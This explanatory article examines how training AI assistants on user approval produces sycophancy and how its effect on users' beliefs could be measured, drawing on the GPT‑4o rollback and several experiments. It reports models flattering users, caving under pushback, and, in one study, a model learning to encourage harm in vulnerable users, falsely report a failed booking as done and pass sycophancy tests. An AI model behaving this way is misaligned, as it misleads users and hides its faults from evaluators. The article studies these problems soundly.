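# How AI assistants optimised for user approval affect what people believe, and how the effect could be measured

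## What does it mean to optimise an assistant for approval, and what counts as an effect on belief?

An AI assistant is a program, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini or Anthropic's Claude, that responds to questions and requests in ordinary language. It is built on a language model, a system that has learned from a very large body of text how to continue a piece of writing. The developer then adjusts the model until people find its answers useful, partly by using records of what people liked. These records, called approval signals, include a user pressing a thumbs-up button, picking one of two answers shown side by side, or coming back the next day.

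Developers have good reason to collect these signals, since people tend to dislike answers that are wrong, rude or irrelevant. But people also tend to like agreement, so an assistant optimised for approval may become sycophantic, meaning that it agrees with, validates or flatters users more than the facts warrant. Finding sycophancy in an assistant does not establish that its users' beliefs have changed. Showing that requires evidence about the users themselves.

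### Where approval acts

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes two points at which user approval influences an assistant. The first is training. OpenAI starts from a model that has already learned from text, trains it further on examples of ideal responses, and then uses reinforcement learning. In this last stage, the model writes responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals rates them, and an update makes the highly rated responses more likely and the poorly rated ones less likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe and in line with OpenAI's published rules for its models, and whether users like it.

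So approval is one ingredient among several, and a lot hangs on its weight. Suppose the overall rating is 90 per cent correctness and 10 per cent liking. A careful answer that scores 0.9 for correctness and 0.5 for liking gets 0.86, and beats a more flattering answer that scores 0.8 and 1.0 and gets 0.82. Raise the weight on liking to 20 per cent and the flattering answer wins, by 0.84 to 0.82. Nobody had to want flattery for this to happen. (The numbers are invented; OpenAI's account doesn't give the real weights.)

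User approval also affects which versions are released. OpenAI runs automated tests, safety checks and hands-on trials by its own experts, and then an A/B test, in which a small number of users get the new version while others keep the old one. The company compares the two on thumbs-up and thumbs-down counts, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. A version that users like more is more likely to be released to everyone, so this step would favour agreeable versions even if thumbs-up ratings were never used in training. Good A/B test results contributed to the release of a GPT‑4o update in April 2025, which OpenAI withdrew within days because it was too sycophantic.

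An A/B test is already an experiment on users, and a well-designed one by the standards of social science, but the outcome it measures is whether users like the assistant. None of the measures that OpenAI lists would show whether users came away with truer or falser beliefs. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter notice about the same update, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That may well help if people come to resent empty praise, but it would not be enough, because long-term satisfaction is still an approval signal and a person can be content for years with a false belief.

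According to the same notice, ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. By 29 September 2026, OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) cited 1.2 billion weekly users. Engadget's *OpenAI Dev Day 2026* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave that number on stage for ChatGPT itself. The latest figure, from a press briefing on 2 December, is "more than 1.2 billion", according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026).

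OpenAI's rivals also have many users. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October that the Gemini app had reached one billion users, according to the Associated Press' *Google misses revenue expectations, Alphabet stock sinks in early after-hours trading* (2026). The Polish broadcaster TVN24 reports in *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia* that Gemini has a billion monthly users and Meta's assistant has more than a billion, but cautions that these monthly counts aren't directly comparable with OpenAI's weekly ones. The figures also shouldn't be added together, because many people presumably use more than one assistant.

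### The parts of a belief

Suppose Marta had a bad cough for three weeks. In the third week she started taking a herbal supplement, and a few days later the cough was gone. She suspects the supplement cured her and asks an assistant whether she is right. In fact, the cough would have cleared up on the same day without it.

One thing the conversation might change is the content of her belief, meaning what she takes to be true. She might go from believing "the supplement cured my cough" to believing "the supplement strengthened my immune system, and that cured my cough". The new belief is just as false as the old one, and she may hold it just as firmly.

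The reply could instead change how confident she is. Suppose she was 60 per cent sure of the claim before she asked, and a warm reply raises that to 80 per cent. This looks bad only because the claim in the example is false; if the supplement had worked, the extra confidence would be an improvement. For the same reason, it takes many beliefs to show whether a person's confidence is generally well placed. Someone is well calibrated if about 80 per cent of the things she is 80 per cent sure of are true.

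An attitude's extremity is its distance from the midpoint of a scale. Suppose Marta rates how far she agrees that people with a cough should take this supplement, from −3 (strongly disagree) through 0 to +3 (strongly agree). If she moves from +1 to +3, her attitude has become more extreme, but she may be no more certain of it. Another person might be completely certain of a position at +1, such as that the supplement is harmless and perhaps worth a try. A move from +2 to −2 reverses the content of an attitude without changing its extremity.

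Accuracy is harder to separate from content and confidence, because it depends on the facts as well as the belief. Marta could go from being 60 per cent sure that the supplement cured her to being 60 per cent sure that the cough ran its course. Her accuracy would change and her confidence wouldn't, but the content of her belief would have changed too. Accuracy changes on its own only when the facts change. If Marta rightly believes that her pills contain no caffeine, and the maker then adds some, her belief becomes false even though she still believes the same thing just as firmly. A conversation can't change accuracy alone, but it can easily change what people believe, or how firmly, without changing how often they are right.

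An average can also hide an effect on belief. Suppose Marta is at +1 on the scale and her brother, who thinks herbal remedies are nonsense, is at −1. Each of them asks an assistant that agrees with its user, and they end up at +2 and −2. Their average is still 0, so a researcher who recorded only the average would find no effect, even though both beliefs shifted and their average extremity (distance from 0) doubled from 1 to 2. A study of sycophancy therefore has to take account of where each person started, because an agreeable assistant pushes these two people apart, whereas one with a fixed slant would push them in the same direction.

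### With the assistant, minus without it

Marta was 60 per cent sure before the conversation and 64 per cent sure a week after it. The four-point rise doesn't measure the assistant's effect, because her confidence would have changed over the week anyway. Without the conversation, she would have gone on feeling well, told the story to a friend or two, and perhaps reached 70 per cent. If so, the assistant lowered her confidence by six points, even though the before-and-after comparison shows a rise.

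The effect of the assistant on Marta is a difference between two outcomes. Call her confidence a week later Y₁ if she has the conversation, and Y₀ if she doesn't. Then

effect = Y₁ − Y₀ = 64 − 70 = −6 points.

Nobody can observe both outcomes. Once Marta has had the conversation, Y₀ is a counterfactual, the outcome that would have occurred without it, and no further data about her can reveal it. Similarly, she knows how her cough went when she took the supplement, but not how it would have gone if she hadn't.

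Comparing people who ask assistants about supplements with people who don't probably wouldn't isolate the assistant's effect on belief, because the two groups probably differed beforehand. Those who ask may be more curious or more invested in the supplement, and the comparison would then mix the effects of that curiosity or investment with the effect of the assistant.

Random assignment gets round this problem. A researcher could take 1,000 people with Marta's history and toss a coin for each. Those who get heads discuss the cough with the assistant, and the rest form a control group that doesn't. Since nothing about a person influences the coin, the two groups should be alike on average in age, stubbornness, faith in herbs and everything nobody thought to measure. The control group's average is therefore a fair estimate of what the first group would have averaged without the assistant. If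 the first group averages 64 per cent and the control group 70, the estimated average effect is −6 points. In practice, so many people already use AI assistants that a comparable group without them is hard to find.

The method measures only the average effect. A result of −6 could mean that everyone dropped six points, or that a third of the people dropped eighteen and the rest didn't move. Chance also affects the result, because a coin flip can put a few more enthusiasts in one group. How much this matters depends on the size of the groups and how widely people's answers vary. That variation is usually measured by the standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance of a person's answer from the group's average. If the standard deviation is 15 points and each group has 500 people, chance alone would typically shift the gap between the groups by about one point, so a gap of six is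 convincing. With 20 people in each group, chance would typically shift it by nearly five points, and a gap of six is weak evidence of an effect.

Studies measure belief on different scales, so researchers often divide the difference between the two averages by the standard deviation. The result is the effect size d:

d = (64 − 70) / 15 = −0.4.

On the seven-point scale from −3 to +3, a drop of 0.6 with a standard deviation of 1.5 also gives a d of −0.4. By a common convention, 0.2 counts as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large, whatever the sign. These labels can make a substantial change sound minor. If people's answers follow a bell curve, a d of −0.4 in this example means that the share who are more than 85 per cent sure falls from about 16 in 100 to about 8 in 100, though the effect is short of "medium". The d also depends on who took part. The same six-point drop among more like-minded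 people, with a standard deviation of 10, would give −0.6.

### Compared with what?

So far, "without the assistant" has meant without any source at all. A control group could instead get a different source, and this choice can reverse the conclusion about the assistant's effect on belief.

Suppose the assistant in the example is an approving one. It replies that Marta's reasoning is sensible and that she clearly knows her own body, then adds in the third paragraph that most coughs of this kind go away by themselves. That last point brings people down to 64 per cent, from the 70 per cent they would have reached alone. A neutral assistant with the same knowledge leaves out the praise and puts the point about coughs first, and people who use it end up at 58 per cent. Others go where they would have gone if assistants didn't exist. Some go to an online forum of supplement enthusiasts and end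 up at 76 per cent, while others go to a pharmacist and end up at 49 per cent.

| What the comparison group gets | Average confidence that the supplement worked | Approving assistant (64%) minus this | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral assistant | 58% | +6 points | +0.4 |
| No source | 70% | −6 points | −0.4 |
| Enthusiasts' forum | 76% | −12 points | −0.8 |
| Pharmacist | 49% | +15 points | +1.0 |

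All of these figures are made up, and the standard deviation is assumed to be 15 points in each row. The approving assistant and its users are the same throughout, and only the comparison changes. The assistant made users 6 points surer of a false claim when compared with a neutral assistant, but 6 points less sure when compared with no source at all. It would be a mistake to take the +6 as proof that assistants spread false beliefs, or the −6 as proof that flattery is harmless.

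A developer deciding how to train the next version needs the comparison between the approving and neutral assistants, because it isolates the effect of approval. The comparison depends on the second assistant being truly neutral, which a chatbot instructed to contradict Marta is not. That chatbot might leave people at 50 per cent, and a study comparing it with the approving assistant would then find a gap of 14 points, with 6 from approval and 8 from contradiction. An approving assistant in a laboratory may also differ from the default assistant, the chatbot as its developer ships it. Researchers can quickly write an instruction to agree and make it as strong as they like, while training on approval signals may produce an assistant that is much milder or agreeable in subtler ways.

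The comparison with no source measures what the conversation adds to a person's own thinking, but it is hard to carry out because people told to avoid assistants for a month will look for answers elsewhere. If half of the control group go to the forum, the group averages 73 per cent instead of 70, and the estimated effect changes from −6 to −9 points even though the assistant hasn't changed.

Measuring how the spread of assistants has changed a society's beliefs requires comparing assistants with the source each person would otherwise have consulted. That source differs from person to person, and the direction of the effect can differ with it. In the example, if half the users would have gone to the forum and half to the pharmacist, average confidence in the false belief would have been 62.5 per cent without assistants, and the approving assistant would seem to have had almost no effect.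 If 70 per cent would have gone to the pharmacist, the average would have been about 57 per cent, and the assistant would have raised it by about 7 percentage points.

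## Does training on approval make assistants agree with people more?

The comparison between an approving assistant and a neutral one matters in practice only if approval signals make assistants more agreeable. They can, and in April 2025 they probably did. Whether they do depends on what people reward when they are wrong, and on how much weight the developer gives to their approval.

### How a score becomes a habit

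Suppose a developer uses Marta's question about the supplement as a training prompt, and reward signals score the model's answers for quality and for approval. A corrective answer gets 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for approval, and an agreeable one gets 0.6 and 0.9. (These numbers are invented, like the others in this example.) If w is the weight on approval, the total rewards are

corrective: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w = 0.8 − 0.3w

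agreeable: 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.6 + 0.3w

The corrective answer scores higher than the alternative as long as w, the weight on approval, is below one third. At a weight of 20 per cent it scores 0.74 against 0.66, and at 50 per cent it scores 0.65 against 0.75.

Training then makes higher-scoring answers more likely. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) calculates how much more likely, using an idealised version of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In this version, each answer's new probability is its old probability multiplied by e^(β × reward), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. The number β measures how strongly training pushes the model towards reward and away from its original behaviour.

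If the model agreed with Marta in 30 per cent of its answers before this training, putting half the weight on approval raises that to 54 per cent with a β of 10 and 76 per cent with a β of 20. Putting only 20 per cent of the weight on approval, with a β of 10, lowers it to 16 per cent. The same procedure, with the same two signals, can therefore increase or reduce sycophancy. A model that initially agreed in only 1 per cent of its answers would still agree in less than 3 per cent after training with half the weight on approval and a β of 10, because training has so few agreeable answers to promote.

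Developers train a second model, called a reward model, on people's choices between pairs of answers, and use it to predict how much people would like a new answer, so that nobody has to rate every answer written during training. The usual method works with the logarithm of the odds that people prefer one answer to the other, so a lopsided choice counts for much more than a close one. Suppose there are ten pairs, each with one agreeable and one corrective answer. In nine of them, 55 per cent of raters pick the agreeable answer. In the tenth, the agreeable answer is dangerous medical advice and only 5 per cent pick it. The average log-odds of picking the agreeable answer are −0.11, so the learned reward favours correction on average, even though most raters preferred agreement in nine of the ten pairs. Counting how often people prefer agreement is therefore not enough to predict what training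 on their choices will do.

### The GPT‑4o update

OpenAI's account of its withdrawn GPT‑4o update describes a shift in weights of this kind. The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT, which was sensible because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

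The checks before release gave little warning. Automated tests, including tests of behaviour, generally produced good results, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but they worried mainly about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT‑4o for a while but had no release test for it. The company gave the favourable test results more weight than its testers' impressions and released the model.

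The rollout began on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI knew something was wrong. The model was flattering people, validating their doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation. On Monday 28 April it began fully restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

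This is good evidence that the update as a whole made the assistant more sycophantic, but weaker evidence that the thumbs-up signal in particular did. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and doesn't describe a version of the update that left out only the thumbs ratings.

The A/B test nearly compared an approving assistant with a neutral one among real users, but it measured only approval and usage. Asking both groups a few questions about how sure they were of something they had just discussed would have made it a study of belief. Once the rollout was complete, no group was left on the old version to ask.

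### Do people reward agreement?

Eighteen months before the update, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for the human preference that this mechanism depends on, in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They first showed that five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were sycophantic in fairly ordinary tasks. The assistants praised an argument more if the user claimed to like it. When a user merely doubted an answer and asked whether the assistant was sure, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98 per cent of questions.

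"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" also analysed 15,000 pairs of responses from a dataset of human preferences that Anthropic uses in training. GPT‑4 labelled how the responses in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and fit with the user's beliefs, and a statistical model estimated how much each feature affected which response people preferred. Matching the user's views was consistently among the strongest predictors. However, truthfulness also made a response more likely to be preferred, and no single feature changed the chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points.

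Optimising for these preferences had mixed effects. When Sharma and colleagues used Claude 2's reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers, the chosen answers agreed less often with a user's wrong suggestion. But as Claude 2 went through reinforcement learning, it more often tailored its feedback to the user's tastes and repeated the user's mistakes. This may be partly because people like to be given reasons. On a set of 266 misconceptions, the reward model scored a persuasive sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95 per cent of the time. A correction that explained the error usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, though on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer scored higher in 45 per cent of cases.

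*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, points out that agreement is often the right response. If the supplement really had cured Marta's cough, an assistant would be right to say so. The researchers therefore graded whether users' claims were valid, as well as how agreeable the responses were, in three collections of human choices, including the Anthropic collection that Sharma and colleagues had used. The figures below are the share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable response, minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

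| Collection | Who chose | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's HH-RLHF | Paid workers playing the user | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to a public site for comparing models | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement is small, and much of it comes from cases where agreement was appropriate. This weakens the explanation that models learn to flatter simply because people like flattery. But the figure for Chatbot Arena is large, at +23.4, and visitors there vote on answers to their own questions. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this kind of feedback produces the most sycophancy, because a person with a misconception ends up judging the answer that corrects it. A thumbs-up in ChatGPT is feedback of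 the same kind. The Chatbot Arena result fits the conjecture but doesn't confirm it, since the three collections differ in many other ways and Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't train a model on any of them.

Shapira and colleagues come closer to testing what training would do. They took factual questions on which a user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the assistant's first answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each, and scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreeing responses earned the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the prompts. Picking the top-scoring response from larger batches increased agreement on those prompts and reduced it on the rest, which were the majority. Even so, a model agreed with users' errors more often overall after reinforcement learning than before it. One possible reason is that strong optimisation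 selects the few responses with extreme scores, and the average reward is a poor guide to those.

### Training on users directly

All of these results concern choices between answers. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied a more direct kind of approval training, in which the model learns from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of the people it is talking to. Another language model simulated those people. The researchers started with Llama‑3‑8B‑Instruct, a small model from Meta whose safety training almost entirely prevented harmful behaviour, and repeatedly retrained it on the ratings.

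The model began behaving badly within a few rounds of training. It learned to encourage simulated users who wanted support for drug use or violence and who rewarded that support. When users revealed their politics in a question, it learned to agree strongly with their views, even extreme ones. When a ticket-booking tool failed without the user seeing it, the model learned to claim that the booking had gone through. Filtering the worst conversations out of the training data stopped that lie, but the model then began to talk users out of making the trip.

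In one version, only 2 per cent of the users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from background details and gave harmful encouragement only to them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It scored no differently from the original model on standard sycophancy tests. An effect on belief could be just as hard to detect. If 2 per cent of an assistant's users became 30 points surer of something false and nobody else changed, average confidence would rise by 0.6 points, an effect size of 0.04 if the standard deviation were 15.

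The simulated users are the weak point of this experiment. Williams and colleagues designed them to reward bad behaviour. They argue that a minority of real people give feedback in a similar way, but they had no real users to check this against. They do show that a model can learn to single out such people if they exist.

### How sycophantic are the models of 2026?

Developers now publish some figures of their own, usually in a system card, a document describing the tests done on a model at release. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.5 included sycophancy in its alignment assessment. For Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, the company used Petri 2.0, its open-source auditing tool, which scores how often a model misbehaves and how severely. According to *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026), the model scored about the same as earlier models from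 Anthropic and OpenAI, and noticeably better than Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.20. Anthropic made these measurements itself, on both its own models and its competitors'. Its expert testers also reported that Opus 4.7 was prone to "sycophantic agreement under pushback". Claude 1.3 had the same weakness, presumably in a much stronger form.

OpenAI gives sycophancy less prominence. The *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT‑6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, has seven headline points, none about sycophancy. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) does report an improvement on emotional reliance among users under 18. That is a related problem, but an assistant could discourage teenagers from depending on it and still agree with most of what they say.

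Bhattacharjee and colleagues, who work at Meta rather than Anthropic, compared 14 models from different companies, including Meta's own. They gave the models 3,298 messages, each from an invented user whose claim was false, contested or impossible to verify, and counted the responses that failed to challenge a claim when they should have. The failure rate ranged from 0.18 per cent to 47.88 per cent, with some of Anthropic's Claude models close to zero. The newest models tested, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT‑5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, date from around the start of 2026, and GPT‑6 Astra isn't included.

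The messages were written to provoke sycophancy, so a rate of 40 per cent doesn't mean that a model gives in to 40 per cent of mistaken users in ordinary use. The grader was a language model that matched human judgements about 92 per cent of the time, which is good enough to separate a model near zero from one near 48 per cent but probably not to rank the models with the lowest rates. Even so, the rates vary so widely that "AI assistants are sycophantic" is now a poor summary, though it was a fair one of the five assistants that Sharma and colleagues tested in 2023. We would therefore learn little about how the least sycophantic models affect their users' beliefs from a study that used one of the most sycophantic.

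### Where else agreement comes from

Assistants may also learn to agree with people before they are trained on approval. A model first learns from an enormous amount of human writing, in which people often agree with each other. It then learns from examples of ideal responses, whose writers may have been more polite than the facts justified. Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in Claude 2 before its reinforcement learning began, so at least some of it came from these earlier stages. The reward model may still be partly responsible. If it had strongly penalised sycophancy, reinforcement learning should have removed the behaviour, and this didn't happen.

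A developer can also reward agreement without consulting any users. In some training, a language model grades answers against written criteria. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write such criteria for 20 attractive values, including empathy and supportiveness, and didn't mention sycophancy. The criteria for social harmony favoured answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers trained a small Llama model under each set of criteria and under its opposite. After 1,000 training steps, unwarranted agreement averaged 39.9 per cent with the attractive values and 36.9 per cent with their opposites, a gap of 3 points, up from 0.3 after ten steps. However, the researchers had chosen these values because they were likely to cause this problem. When they picked 20 values at random, some increased unwarranted agreement and others reduced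 it.

Memory may also make assistants agree with people more. OpenAI said after the GPT‑4o episode that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect. The Meta study provides some evidence of one. Putting a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message increased unwarranted agreement in all 14 models, by 7 percentage points on average, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT‑4o Mini. Someone else's profile made little difference. The effect of the user's own profile fell to about 4 points when a long conversation about science and mathematics came between it and the message. The profiles were synthetic and tidy, so real memories may have a different effect. Still, an experiment that gives participants new accounts could easily be testing a less agreeable assistant than the one they normally use.

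How open users seem to disagreement also affects how often models challenge them. In the same test, with no profile, the models failed to challenge 34 per cent of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14 per cent from users who seemed open to it. If real conversations follow this pattern, assistants are less likely to correct people who are unwilling to hear a correction.

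Memory and prompting aren't really alternatives to approval training as explanations for agreement. A model can infer what the user would like to hear from a profile or a stubborn tone, and approval training may have taught it to act on such information. The model in the experiment by Williams and colleagues learned to do this.

However, developers now have reasons to train models to agree less. After withdrawing the update, OpenAI promised to change its training techniques and system prompts to steer models away from sycophancy, add sycophancy tests to its release process, and let behaviour problems block a launch. Shapira and colleagues propose a more exact remedy. They would subtract a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false claim, making the penalty just large enough to stop training from making the model more agreeable than it was at the start. In Marta's case,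 with half the weight on approval, the penalty is 0.10. This lowers the agreeable answer's reward to 0.65, the same as the corrective one's, so the model agrees with her 30 per cent of the time, as before. They haven't trained a model this way, and doing so would require a way to tell during training when the user is wrong. That is easy enough for a trivia question, but much harder for one person's account of how her cough went away.

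## Does one conversation with an agreeable chatbot change what people believe?

A few minutes with an agreeable chatbot can make people surer of what they already think, and sometimes more extreme. The evidence is fairly clear in experiments that compare a chatbot instructed to agree with one that argues back. The effect of a default assistant is less settled. In one experiment it barely changed how extreme people's political attitudes were, and in another it made people surer of answers that were mostly wrong. In the largest experiment, an assistant set up to resemble ChatGPT moved people's decisions away from their first inclination.

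### Political attitudes

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 3,285 people talked to chatbots about divisive political topics. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the designs. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT‑4o. Three groups discussed gun control. The first group's chatbot had no special instructions, the second's was told to validate the person's perspective, and the third's was told to question the person's beliefs and open them up to other views. A control group talked to the chatbot about a non-political topic, owning dogs and cats. Everyone rated their support for gun control, and how certain they were about it, before and after the conversation.

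Iyer (2025), in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, reports that the agreeable chatbot increased attitude extremity by 2.68 percentage points and certainty by 4.04. The disagreeable chatbot reduced extremity by 2.28 points compared with the control group. These effects are small. If the scale ran from 0 to 100, someone who supported gun control at 80 would end up at about 83. But the changes came from a single short chat about a topic most Americans had presumably argued about before.

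GPT‑4o without instructions, the experiment's closest test of ordinary use, did not significantly increase extremity, although the researchers had predicted that it would. This result doesn't rule out an increase of about one point, but the 2.68-point increase was found with a chatbot instructed to agree.

The second experiment, with 1,019 people, used GPT‑5 and new topics: abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. Across the experiments, agreeable chatbots made people's views more extreme and made people more certain of them, while disagreeable chatbots reduced both extremity and certainty.

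The third experiment, with 1,183 people, tested whether this effect came from the agreeable chatbot's validation or from the facts it supplied, since a chatbot that agrees with a supporter of gun control will tend to bring up facts that favour gun control. Rathje and colleagues used GPT‑5, Claude and Gemini to make two versions of each chatbot, one that supplied facts and one that only agreed or disagreed. The agreeable chatbot left people more extreme than the disagreeable one when both supplied facts, but Iyer reports no difference in extremity when they didn't. People's enjoyment of the conversation came from the validation.

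The part of sycophancy that people enjoy seems largely separate from the part that moves their attitudes, which matters for approval training. A developer could remove every compliment from an assistant and leave most of its effect on political attitudes in place if the assistant still chose facts to suit the user.

After talking to agreeable chatbots, people were also more likely to rate themselves as better than average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. They considered the agreeable chatbots unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased. This may help to explain why one-sided facts worked, since people have little reason to discount information from a source they think is neutral.

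The disagreeable chatbot in these experiments resembles those in a separate line of research, which tests whether chatbots can be used to change people's minds deliberately. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) cites several such experiments, including one in which conversations with a chatbot durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories. In this research, the researcher chooses the direction in which beliefs should change. A persuasive chatbot might push everyone towards gun control, while a depolarising one would push both sides towards the middle. An agreeable chatbot instead supports whatever view the user already leans towards. The persuasion experiments establish that a conversation with a chatbot can change beliefs, but they are poor evidence about the effects of a chatbot that avoids arguing with its users.

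### Who was in the wrong?

People also ask assistants about quarrels with friends and relatives, where there is often no factual answer to look up. For *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first put 11,587 queries to 11 models, including GPT‑4o, Claude and Gemini, and counted how often the answers explicitly endorsed what the user had done or planned to do.

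On 3,027 general requests for advice, people endorsed the action 39 per cent of the time. The models averaged about 87 per cent, if the reported difference of 48 is in percentage points, as it appears to be. On 6,560 statements describing harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, the models endorsed the act 47 per cent of the time.

The remaining 2,000 queries came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether they were in the wrong. Cheng and colleagues used only posts where the vote went against the poster, and the models still sided with the poster in 51 per cent of cases. The human rate for comparison is 0 per cent only because the researchers selected the posts this way. A new group of readers would surely have sided with a few of the posters. Cheng and colleagues report that their finding holds with other human baselines, and 51 per cent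 is high compared with any plausible baseline.

Three experiments with 2,405 people then tested how such endorsement affects people. In the first two, 1,605 people imagined themselves in one of four conflicts from the forum. In each conflict, the forum's readers had judged the person to be in the wrong, but GPT‑4o had taken the person's side. Participants read a reply that either endorsed their behaviour or agreed with the forum's readers, and rated how right they thought they were and how willing they were to make amends. In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds.

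| Experiment | Feeling "in the right" | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, varying how warm the reply was (804 people) | +2.07 (1.75 to 2.39) | −1.34 (−1.65 to −1.03) |
| Imagined conflict, varying whether the reply seemed to come from a person or an AI (801 people) | +1.55 (1.21 to 1.88) | −1.04 (−1.36 to −0.71) |
| Real conflict, live chat (800 people) | +1.03 (0.81 to 1.26) | −0.49 (−0.75 to −0.22) |

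The numbers are points on the rating scale, with 95 per cent confidence intervals (the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data) in brackets. The increases in feeling right are roughly 62, 43 and 25 per cent. These figures imply that the average rose from about 3.3 to about 5.4 in the first experiment, and from about 4.1 to 5.1 in the live chats. The effect was smaller for real conflicts, perhaps because people start with firmer views of their own quarrels than of ones they have just read about.

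The effect did not differ significantly between warm and machine-like replies, or with whether people thought a human or an AI had written them. Labelling AI advice would therefore probably not protect anyone. The effect was stronger among people who thought the adviser was objective, which fits what Rathje and colleagues found about perceived bias.

These are the largest effects in this literature, but some of the 1.03-point gap may come from the comparison chatbot's criticism rather than the sycophantic chatbot's agreement. In example conversations that The Decoder reproduced, one person had left a sibling out of an invitation. The sycophantic chatbot supported the decision, while the other called it unjustified and urged the person to consider the sibling's perspective. The experiment had no neutral group, so it can't show how much of the gap came from criticism.

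In the imagined conflicts, the forum's verdict gives some reason to think that people who felt more in the right were mistaken. The experiment on real conflicts had only the participants' own accounts, and some of those 800 people were presumably right, so it can't show that agreement made them less accurate.

### Surer, but no nearer the truth

Researchers need a question with a known answer to test whether a chatbot's agreement leads people to wrong conclusions. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) used a puzzle in which people look for the rule behind sets of three numbers. They also argue mathematically that agreement can mislead even someone who reasons perfectly.

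Suppose Marta has seen the numbers 2-4-6 and can think of two possible rules, "even numbers that go up by two" and "any even numbers". She gives each a 50 per cent chance. The second rule is the true one, and let's say that a quarter of the sets it produces happen to go up by two. (That fraction is invented.)

She guesses the first rule and asks the chatbot for another example. An agreeable chatbot gives her one that fits her guess, 8-10-12. The first rule was certain to produce a set that goes up by two, and the second had only a 25 per cent chance of doing so. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, her confidence in the first rule should now be

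(0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.25) = 0.8.

One more example of the same kind raises her confidence to 94 per cent. Her arithmetic is correct, but she has wrongly assumed that 8-10-12 was drawn at random from the true rule. The chatbot chose it to fit her guess, and would have done so whichever rule was true. It therefore gave her no evidence about the rule, and she should have stayed at 50 per cent. If the chatbot had drawn its example at random from the true rule, there would have been a 75 per cent chance of one like 4-18-10, which would have ruled out her guess.

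The average across many people hides this. Suppose half of the people with Marta's beliefs guess the first rule and half the second, and the chatbot fits its example to each guess. Everyone who guessed the first rule is now 80 per cent sure of it. Among those who guessed the second, a quarter happen to see a set that goes up by two and also become 80 per cent sure of the first rule, and the rest drop to zero. The average confidence in the first rule is

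0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × (0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0) = 0.5,

exactly where it began. With examples drawn from the true rule, it would have fallen to 0.2. Batista and Griffiths prove the general version. When a chatbot picks evidence to match each user's guess, a population of ideal reasoners makes no progress towards the truth on average, while an individual who keeps getting examples that fit the same guess becomes steadily surer of it.

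None of this involves wishful thinking, but the argument does depend on Marta not knowing how the chatbot picks its examples. If she knew, she could ignore them.

557 people played this game with GPT‑5.1 for three rounds. The true rule was that all three numbers had to be even. Everyone saw 2-4-6 first, and the chatbot supplied the sets for the next two rounds. In each round, people guessed the rule and said how likely they thought their guess was to be correct. The researchers varied the chatbot's instructions.

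| Chatbot's instructions | Share who found the rule |
|---|---|
| Give examples that fit the person's guess | 8.4% |
| Give examples that break the person's guess | 14.1% |
| Give random sets of even numbers | 29.5% |
| Praise the person's thinking, with no instructions about examples | 11.8% |
| None beyond running the game (default) | 5.9% |

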